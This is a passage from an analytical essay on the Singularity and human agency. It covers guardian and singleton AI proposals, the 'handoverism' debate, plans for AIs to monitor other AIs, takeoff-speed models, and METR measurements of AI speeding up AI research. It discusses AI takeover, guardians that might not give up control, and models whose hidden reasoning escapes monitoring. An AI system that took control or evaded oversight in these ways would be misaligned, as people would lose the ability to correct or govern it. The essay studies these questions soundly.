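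The tax has to apply to everyone. If an untaxed group escaped with a millionth of everyone else's resources and kept its faster growth, it would catch up in about 1,400 years. That is a short time for a civilisation that spreads among the stars, so the singleton would have to watch for defectors for as long as it wanted the arrangement to last. The powers it needed for this would also let it oppress everyone, and Bostrom acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad.

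### Choosing the guardian's goals

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that such a machine should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act only where the answers agreed. He did not want programmers to build in their own moral opinions, because people in most earlier ages accepted things that later generations found appalling, and our own age is unlikely to be an exception.

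Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. A machine that knows this should give him box B. This case is easy because he would thank the machine as soon as he looked inside. A religious believer who would leave her church if she knew more is a harder case, because she might not accept that a better-informed version of herself speaks for her.

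One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. In his scheme, though, hypothetical, better-informed versions of people are in charge, and living people make the decisions only if those versions would want them to. They might well want this, since most people value making their own choices and even their own mistakes. The machine would then interfere very little. Yudkowsky also considered a human "last judge", who could look at the result and veto it but not edit it.

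People might still disagree about punishment or the treatment of animals no matter how long they thought about it. Yudkowsky's machine would then hold back, which is sensible when doing nothing is neutral. But if people disagree about whether minds may copy themselves without limit, doing nothing favours the minds that copy themselves.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary guardian in 2012. His "Nanny AI" would be more intelligent than people, though not overwhelmingly so, and would control worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, while people learned how to bring about a better Singularity. Goertzel also wanted it to:

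- help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods
- avoid changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- give up control within 200 years.

Goertzel's intended successor was a more intelligent AI, so people would not get control back. Their influence would come while the guardian was in place, when they could help decide what came next. Under the majority rule, the machine itself would have to judge what people would oppose if they knew about it, so they would not hold a true veto. The rule also offers little to a small group that most people dislike. A guardian able to stop everyone else could ignore the time limit, so people would be relying on it to retire voluntarily two centuries later.

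### Life in the Culture

The most detailed picture of life under guardians comes from fiction. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote a series about the Culture, a galactic society that first appeared in *Consider Phlebas* (1987). Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds. The people neither have nor need money. They live for centuries, change their bodies as they like and may leave whenever they want. When the Culture went to war with the Idiran empire, a faction that objected split off.

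People in the Culture are safe, and in private life they are freer than anyone now alive. They have much less say in large decisions. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly manoeuvres the Culture towards war with a cruel neighbouring species, and the human characters mostly carry out parts of plans they do not understand.

Even the private freedom depends on the Minds. A Mind could read anyone's thoughts, and the Minds' opinion of one another is what protects people from this. In *Excession*, the others shun a ship that reads thoughts without permission. The people govern themselves, but they could not defend their self-government if the Minds stopped caring. Banks made his Minds benevolent by writing them that way, so the novels are evidence of what such a life might be like, but not that anyone could bring it about.

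Yudkowsky objected to this life even if the Minds stay kind. In his 2008 essay *Amputation of Destiny*, he complained that the Culture's humans are no longer the main characters of their own story. They live alongside beings who are far better at everything important, so what humans do makes little difference. He thought it would be better for humanity to grow up gradually before creating such beings. If people needed a superintelligence sooner, he wanted one that was not a person, so that it would be more like a new set of natural laws than a new ruling class.

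This removes the rival main characters, but it does not necessarily give people anything important to do. Bostrom took up that problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he assumed that everything had gone well and asked what purpose people would have once technology could do whatever they could do. People would lose paid work, but the deeper problem is that many leisure activities would lose their point as well. Someone who exercises to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and parents might find that a robot was better at bringing up their children.

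Bostrom argues that people could still enjoy themselves, appreciate beauty and take up activities for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they set themselves the goal of getting a ball into a hole with a club, even though they could carry it there. Other people can supply purposes too. If a friend wants a song that you have written, a better song by a machine is no substitute, and a tradition may require human beings to continue it.

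People could have these purposes and still lose all influence over public affairs. A vote that the guardian would overrule if it came out badly is much like a game of golf, which people can take seriously and play well even though the result decides nothing outside the game. *Deep Utopia* does not promise influence over public affairs to people who want it for its own sake.

### Keeping people in charge

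Some people in the technology industry assume that humans will lose control to AI. Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes Elon Musk as saying, "AI's gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans." Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, attacked this assumption, which he called the "silent consensus", in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. He said that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

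Ball later adapted the lecture into an essay on OpenAI's blog, *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views, not the company's. He starts from the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues described, using the example of a firm that runs better without people. Some who expect humans to give up control hope that the machines will think highly of humans and share the wealth. Others expect a few people to become extraordinarily powerful, or everyone to lose power together. In Ball's view, all of these futures end human primacy.

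One of Ball's two reasons for rejecting the consensus was its record. As The Harvard Crimson reported, he argued that if someone had described today's AI five or ten years ago to people who held that view, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence that job losses can lag well behind what machines can do. It is weaker evidence about the firm in his example, because today's businesses still need people for many of the steps between the tasks that AI does well. Ball conceded that he could be wrong. If autonomous companies began to beat human ones, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window."

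His other reason was moral. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued that humans are justified in keeping control of civilisation because they built it. In his view, AI systems might join the conversation, but it should remain a human one. He called this attitude "human chauvinism".

Ball had explained what he would do about it before the lecture, in an interview with Marc Berruezo, *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (2026), and in his August blog post *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). His main proposals were:

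- The law should explicitly bar AI systems from owning property, and should limit their hold on real estate and their ability to transform the physical world on their own.
- Political and economic power should be spread widely enough that ordinary people's preferences go on mattering.
- When an AI takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders, it should be possible to trace the action to a responsible human or a human-controlled organisation.
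- Governments should work out how to slow the development of AI, so that they can do so if they need to.

The first proposal, Ball's, is nearly the reverse of Salib and Goldstein's, which would let AIs own property so that they had something to lose. Ball would bar machines from ever owning land. They would have to rent it, so human landlords would always have something the machines needed. But the ban is easy to evade. A man who owns a company on paper and signs whatever its AI recommends is obeying the law, and an investigator could trace every decision to him. For the rule to preserve human control, he would have to understand the AI's recommendations and be able to reject them without going bankrupt.

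Ball told Berruezo that AIs acting as independent economic agents are probably inevitable now, but that people can still choose the laws these agents operate under. He also suggested slowing the growth of AI's intelligence for six to twelve months while researchers worked on making models easier to monitor. Current models can do more and more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder for people to check.

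The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, agreed with Ball that humans should stay in charge but thought he could not defend the idea. It said he was prepared to restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps to nationalise the industry. The magazine said this would amount to a monopoly, presumably one that included OpenAI. In his published principles, however, Ball calls for individuals to have broad access to AI and says that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. But he also accepts that a small class of serious risks requires collective action, in which case someone would have to hold the dangerous knowledge.

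The magazine also complains that Ball offers people more knowledge and power but says nothing about virtue. It points out that making Sam Altman infinitely knowledgeable would not make him care more about human autonomy. This is right, and human rule needs people who will turn down a profitable handover. But a virtuous firm that refused to automate could lose its customers to a less virtuous one, so virtue would probably do more good among the voters and officials who set the rules for every firm.

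### The dispute over handover

By November 2026, the idea of deliberately giving control to a benevolent AI had a name, "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that people in San Francisco commonly treat it as one of the better outcomes. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that he would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and she asks where most of humanity would get to consent.

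The news site Axios attributed a similar view to some Anthropic employees, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. The company disputed this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the view in a statement printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he argued, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta also rejected handing society over to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, but added that avoiding this would probably require the whole industry to change course.

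Amodei's argument applies even if the machine is competent and kind, so it answers Alexander better than doubts about alignment do. But it depends on there being a workable form of human government to prefer, and the commentator thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks nobody has one. The only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI.

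The computer scientist Boaz Barak is thezvi's example of someone trying to find another way. In Barak's plan, people use well-behaved AIs to monitor the others, and use the lead this gives them to keep any misaligned AI too weak to endanger the world. According to thezvi, Barak accepts that people would lose control on the present path, and that his plan needs a limit on the speed of progress which he does not know how to set. The plan also leaves people relying on the machines that do the monitoring. If those machines understood the danger much better than their supervisors did, the supervisors would have to trust their judgment of what counted as a threat, and the machines would differ little from a guardian.

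### Favouring humans as such

Ball used the term "human chauvinism" proudly, but philosophers have mostly used it as an accusation. Mylius's *Three Types of Anthropocentrism* traces this use to Richard Routley, who in 1973 asked readers to imagine the last person alive destroying every other living thing within reach. Most people think this would be wrong, but it would not be if only human interests counted.

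Machines with interests of their own would make the difficulty much worse. A hundred billion machine minds that each counted for a tenth as much as a person would together outweigh all eight billion humans. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review essay on three recent books about the moral standing of animals and machines, argues that humanity deserves "radical deprioritization" if certain ethical principles are correct. Readers can accept that result or take it as proof that something is wrong with the principles.

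Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of the second response in *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that things will never go well in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Williams thought that a person who sided with the aliens because their reasoning was impartial would have misunderstood his own position, and should be asked which side he is on. He held that loyalty to humanity, like loyalty to one's family, needs no impartial justification.

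Loyalty of that kind justifies people in defending themselves, but it does not so easily justify ruling others, since many empires have been loyal to their own people. Moral standing, however, does not give anyone a right to rule. Children have moral standing but cannot vote, and foreigners have it but get no say in the laws of countries where they do not live. People could therefore give full weight to a machine's suffering and still allow only humans to govern.

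This defence weakens the longer the machines live under that government. A permanent class of intelligent adults who may not own anything or vote looks more like a subject people than a group of children. Human rule is easiest to justify if the machines have no interests that anyone could violate, so its supporters have their own reason to want what Yudkowsky wanted, a superintelligence that is not a person.

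### If the first design is wrong

Under a guardian, people could count on survival and probably on self-government, but only while the guardian's values lasted. Under human rule, some people would also steer the future, but not everyone would. Most people in a dictatorship have no say today, and machines that obey their owners perfectly could make such a government permanent. Ball regards this sort of danger as the most serious in the long run. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he warns in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that automated armies and data centres could mean rulers no longer need their people.

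Bryan Caplan has argued that totalitarian governments have had two main weaknesses: their leaders die and may be succeeded by people who don't share their beliefs, and their subjects can see that people in freer countries live better. A world government would remove the second weakness whether humans or machines ran it, and a machine guardian would also remove the first. A bad machine guardian would therefore be harder to escape than a bad human government. But a good human government would also be less stable than a good guardian, because its leaders would die and later ones might give machines powers that earlier leaders had refused them.

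A great advantage of human rule is that people can correct it as long as they keep the power to do so. But they would have to keep that power every year, whereas the main risk with a guardian comes at the start. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first guardian has the wrong goals, and a 0.5% chance each year that human rule breaks down for good. After 21 years, the chance that human rule has failed would also be 10%. After 200 years, the term Goertzel gave his Nanny AI, it would be 63%.

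The figures are invented, but they suggest that human rule could be more useful for gaining time than as a permanent settlement. If ten years of research cut the chance of a wrong design from 10% to 1%, waiting would lower the total risk to just under 6%. If the research took more than 19 years, waiting would no longer be worthwhile.

This covers only the danger of losing control by accident. Someone who agrees with Amodei that government by AI is wrong even when it works would not consider a guardian that governed well a good outcome, and would keep humans in charge for as long as people could manage it.

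## The case that growth would not run away, and the evidence so far

Delay helps people only if machines do not get far ahead of them in the meantime. Vinge thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. Most of his critics in 1998 accepted that machines might one day become smarter than people, but expected progress to stay slow enough for the rest of the world to keep up.

### A simple model of self-improvement

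One equation captures much of the disagreement:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*k*

Here *I* is the intelligence of whoever does the research, *c* sets the general pace, and *k* measures how strongly extra intelligence speeds up progress. If *k* is 1, growth is exponential and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If *k* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and *I* reaches infinity in a finite time.

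With *k* = 1.5, *c* = 1 and *I* = 1 at the start, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)², which becomes infinite at *t* = 2. The first doubling takes about 0.59 units of time and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units.

| Time | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
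| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.98 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |

No real system would follow the last column all the way to *t* = 2. Machines need energy and chips, experiments take time, and signals can't travel faster than light, so *k* or *c* would have to fall before then. Vinge never claimed that anything would become infinite. But these limits may come too late to help people, because with a tenth of the time left, the machines in the last column are already 100 times as intelligent as they were at the start.

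Slow growth can also take intelligence far above its starting level. With *k* = 0.5, intelligence reaches 100 at *t* = 18 instead of 1.8. If *k* is below 1, people would therefore have longer to prepare, but it would take a further argument to show that machines would stay near the human level.

The model also assumes that intelligence has a natural scale, but nobody has found one. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so the same machines can seem to improve faster and faster on one scale and at a constant rate on another.

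### The objections of 1998

People make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Hanson thought people who expected a runaway were instead picturing an engineer who repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter and finds the task equally hard each time. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so extra years of study eventually add less. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but the rise was steady and did not accelerate. Chip designers had better computers every year, but Moore's law did not speed up, because chips were also getting harder to design.

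Hanson added that a cheaper way of thinking might raise output once without raising the growth rate afterwards. On the mailing list, he took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although human brains ran no faster, and that growth hardly changed when computers later became vastly faster.

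These examples are good evidence that better tools need not push *k* above 1, but weaker evidence about machines that replace the people using the tools. If a computer does 90% of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job can go at most ten times faster. That limit disappears once a machine can do the last 10% too, which no machine could do for chip designers in the 1990s. Even then, the work might get harder faster than the machines improved.

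Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He was sure that people would eventually build AI of human ability, but he did not see why it would quickly go further. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make people much smarter. He also argued that a faster mind would still have to wait for the results of its experiments. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries. His comparison with cognitive scientists does not quite hold, though, because AI developers with enough computers can copy a model a thousand times and try a different change in each copy, which cognitive scientists cannot do with a brain.

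Benford argued that a "simple resistive term" can turn any singularity into something non-singular. He had in mind glitches, power failures and the anger of people left behind. In the model, resistance might grow with the square of intelligence:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^1.5 − 0.1 × *I*²

Growth now stops at *I* = 100, where gains and losses balance. If the resistance were a tenth as strong, growth would stop at 10,000. Benford is almost certainly right that there is some resistance, but his argument does not establish how strong it is. Vinge replied that some apparently immovable barriers might turn out to be misconceptions.

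### AI as normal technology

The best-known sceptical case today is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society in roughly the way earlier technologies did, not because they expect its effects to be minor. They compare it to the industrial revolution. First the methods improve, then companies turn them into products, then some people begin to use the products, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around the technology, which is the slowest step and can take decades.

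*What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan's keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, uses electricity as its main example. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which did not work well. The real benefit came when they delivered power wherever a worker needed it and arranged the factory around an assembly line. This took about 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan thinks this kind of reorganisation has hardly begun for AI, even in software engineering.

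In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems improving themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but does not worry much about it, and he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The history of electricity supports his view of how quickly a whole economy can change. It is weaker evidence of how quickly AI itself can improve, because an AI company can reorganise its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or factories. Machines could become superhuman at AI research while most office workers were still learning to use models from the year before.

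### What the capability measurements show

METR, a research nonprofit, produces the most widely cited measurements of AI progress. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long professionals take on tasks that METR expects the model to complete successfully half the time.

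Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The choice of tasks also affects estimates for older models. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made the trend steeper.

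In 2025, METR fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve to data ending in March of that year. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in finite time, as the model does when *k* is above 1. The exponential curve fitted much better, which is evidence against a runaway up to that point, but AI had done little AI research by then.

A tenfold rise in time horizon also does not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that longer tasks do get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early progress looks more impressive on METR's chart than it was.

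METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concluded that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse at tasks requiring judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

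Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and has since risen at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. A steady rise on this index is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons, because the two use different scales. But public models are only part of the evidence, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them.

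### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its AI, Claude, was leading. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But the company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. These findings are compatible, because a company can hand a quarter of its work to AI and still gain little speed if other steps limit the overall pace.

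Two months later, METR came closer to finding a doubling. Its researchers had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main result: benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models.

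According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. On a simple reading, without AI, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its earlier speed. Staff mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, and individual gains do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

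There are reasons to be cautious about the main result as well:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on everything else.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look fast by comparison.
- The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with public models alone, someone could argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace.
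- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's own team.

Even if the pace did double, this could be either the start of a runaway or the kind of one-time gain that Hanson described. In the model, a one-time gain would double *c* and leave *k* unchanged, so progress would be twice as fast from then on but would not keep accelerating. In a runaway, the pace would double again, and the second doubling would take less time than the first.

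Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the strength of the feedback directly. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They may make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which makes it a better researcher. Progress accelerates by itself if

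*a* + *b* × *d* > 1,

where *a* is the effect of existing algorithms on finding new ones, *b* is the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities, and *d* is the effect of those abilities on research. Each is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change that follows from a 1% increase. The total plays the part of *k*.

For example, if *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and growth slows down. If AI becomes more useful in research and *d* rises to 0.7, the total is 1.06 and growth accelerates. A modest change in how much AI helps can therefore have a large effect on growth. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone has been well below 1, which agrees with Hanson's point that easy gains run out.

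Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each additional point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for growth to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived. By this measure, growth was not running away as of September 2026, although they think the feedback has been getting stronger. Their analysis predates METR's findings about Anthropic, which appeared in November.

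Growth could also accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose a system splits its computing time equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process instantaneous, the system would only be twice as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the delay before an improvement leads to better research. If a company needs six months to train each new model, it cannot benefit from a new one every week, however good the models are.

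Revenue can sustain the feedback loop when better algorithms alone would not. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. This loop already operates inside AI companies, but it needs factories and power stations, so it will probably be slower than one that runs entirely in software.

### What AI researchers can hand over

OpenAI's records come closer to ordinary research than a benchmark does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed real research tasks without help:

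| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that a runaway is close, concludes from such data that the famous charts are misleading. He argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks with clear answers, while real work is messy, and that the gap between forecasts and practice has been widening. METR's charts show the best models succeeding half the time on tasks that would take a person well over ten hours, yet OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

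He is right about the present gap. But the same records show that success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so they do not suggest that progress in real research has stopped. It would help to know whether agents are getting better at choosing what to research, a skill that is hard to score and may matter most.

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives a clearer example of easy gains running out. Volunteers had made 82 improvements, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per attempt to improve an already very fast version. The two best models gained about 1% and 1.5%, while two others made no real progress. People spent an estimated $2,500 for each 1%, so the best agents were competitive only on small budgets.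 Newer models may do better, but they will also start from a version that others have already improved.

### The signs Vinge named in advance

In his 1998 replies, Vinge described a possible future without a Singularity, in which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. A million times more computing power is about 20 doublings, so it would bring only about 20 equal steps of improvement. Vinge called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". He did not present it as a real law, but he thought people could tell whether they were heading toward such a future by looking at how programmers worked.

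If people kept building large systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's law and expect things to go wrong. He thought a Singularity was more likely if they turned to less predictable methods closer to biology. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years, the most powerful systems might best be described in animal or at least biological terms.

This sign has appeared. Neural networks, which are loosely modeled on the brain, began winning major image-recognition contests around 2012, within Vinge's period. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, "grown" in the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe, though much of the software around them is still ordinary code. The success of neural networks shows only that one obstacle was smaller than Vinge feared, not that *k* is above 1.

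There has so far been no lasting technological unemployment, by which Vinge meant people being unable to find work anywhere, as opposed to jobs moving from one industry to another. There are some early signs of strain. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen relative to that of older colleagues in the occupations most exposed to AI. But the much wider unemployment that Ball said many people would have predicted has not come. Factories changed slowly after adopting electricity, which suggests that the absence of widespread unemployment is only weak evidence against runaway growth.

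Vinge's other sign was that the most effective research organisations would no longer suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. This has appeared only in part. Researchers at OpenAI said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months, so the agents already replace a good deal of labour. But OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work and has been hiring for safety research. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million, which it would have had little reason to do if machines could do the same work.

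### Why speed matters for agency

Suppose one unit of time in the model is five years. Machines then become 100 times as intelligent in nine years with *k* = 1.5, 23 years with exponential growth, and 90 years with *k* = 0.5. Nine years is about two terms of a typical parliament. In 90 years, people could pass laws, see them fail and replace them several times. They would also have decades to learn how to give machines the right goals.

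The speed of growth also affects how many people have a say. Suppose two companies follow the same equation, and one starts 10% behind. If growth is exponential, it stays 10% behind. With *k* = 1.5, the leader reaches 10,000 at *t* = 1.98, when its rival has reached only about 243, a 41-fold gap. Whoever controlled the leading machine might then be able to impose a singleton. With slower growth, several powers would be more likely to stay close enough in strength to need agreements with one another.

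But a slow takeoff would not by itself keep people in charge, because firms and governments could still hand over their decisions to AI one at a time, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. People would have more chances to stop this, but they would still have to act on them.

They would also have to know how fast AI development was accelerating. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts to METR's report, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder for others to check. His reason is serious, but withholding such details means that a government relying on public information could learn of a dangerous acceleration only after much of its time to respond had gone.

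## Would superhuman minds be beyond human understanding?

Openness about AI research helps people only if they can understand the research. Vinge doubted that anyone could understand the world after the Singularity. In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview that his critics quoted in 1998, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". If he was right, people could not plan for that world, and it is hard to see how they could help run it.

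### The goldfish argument

Vinge thought people would be no more able to understand the world after the Singularity than a goldfish could understand the twenty-first century. He liked to contrast the goldfish with Mark Twain, who would understand this century within a day or two if a time machine brought him here. People have been in Twain's position with past inventions, which had surprising consequences that they could make sense of afterwards.

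Hanson replied that goldfish seem unable to think abstractly at all, so the difference between them and people is not just one of degree. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims, and humans became general when they acquired language. Even a very stupid computer can handle almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. Hanson also thought the sciences of mind were mature enough for people to learn a good deal from them about minds more capable than their own. Understanding such minds might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think people couldn't learn them, since researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously.

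This greatly weakens the comparison, because the step from no abstract thought to some may happen only once. It doesn't rule out a second step of the same kind, since a goldfish can't notice what it lacks and people might not either. But Vinge needed a reason to expect a second step, and this is only a reason to keep the possibility open.

Bostrom disputed a practical consequence of Vinge's claim, that if nobody can foresee how present actions will affect the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. He thought people could predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences from economics, and more from their makers' values. His "track hypothesis" was that a superintelligence would gradually arrange the world to contain as much as possible of whatever it valued. A list of the values influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence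 was built would therefore also be a list of possible futures. This method works only if the makers can give a machine the values they intend, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

Bostrom accepted that people might be unable to imagine how it would feel to live in such a future. In that sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, even if people could predict much of what posthumans did.

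Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and pointed out that a prediction only has to identify some futures as more likely than others. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would win the 1996 American election, but the evidence beforehand strongly favoured him. Physics also excludes some futures. Even a superintelligence very probably can't send signals faster than light, because such signals would allow messages into the past. In 1982 two groups of physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be.

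He was less sure about political and social institutions, which people find hard to forecast even in their own society. This is a large exception for human agency, because the speed of light limits how fast a superintelligence can send a message but does not determine whether it will let people vote.

In a list post about Vinge's idea, Hal Finney asked how badly insects really do at predicting humans. A butterfly has no understanding of people, but it avoids large animals, and this usually works. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. Insects predict human behaviour fairly well in the few ways that matter to them, so people might likewise foresee some of what posthumans would do without understanding their thoughts. However, insects acquired these instincts through natural selection, which kills the individuals that predict badly, and people would want a less deadly way to learn.

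### How far Vinge gave way

In his replies, Vinge said the commentators had criticised this claim most often. He admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, although his intuition still favoured the strong version. He was confident only of his milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable".

Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Their main remaining disagreement was about timing. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would accept that another billion years of progress could produce a world very hard to imagine. Vinge expected such a world within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

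Vinge also described a superhuman mind that people might partly understand. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably small, and people rely on the rest for things like creativity. A superhuman mind could have the same structure on a much larger scale, with lower-level processes that gather and compare vast amounts of information and a top-level agent that uses it to make decisions. That agent might not think much more deeply than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition.

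People could talk to such an agent and might find it easy to get on with. But it might be unable to explain its own decisions, just as someone who recognises a face cannot say how they did it. People might therefore know the agent well without knowing why the whole mind acted as it did.

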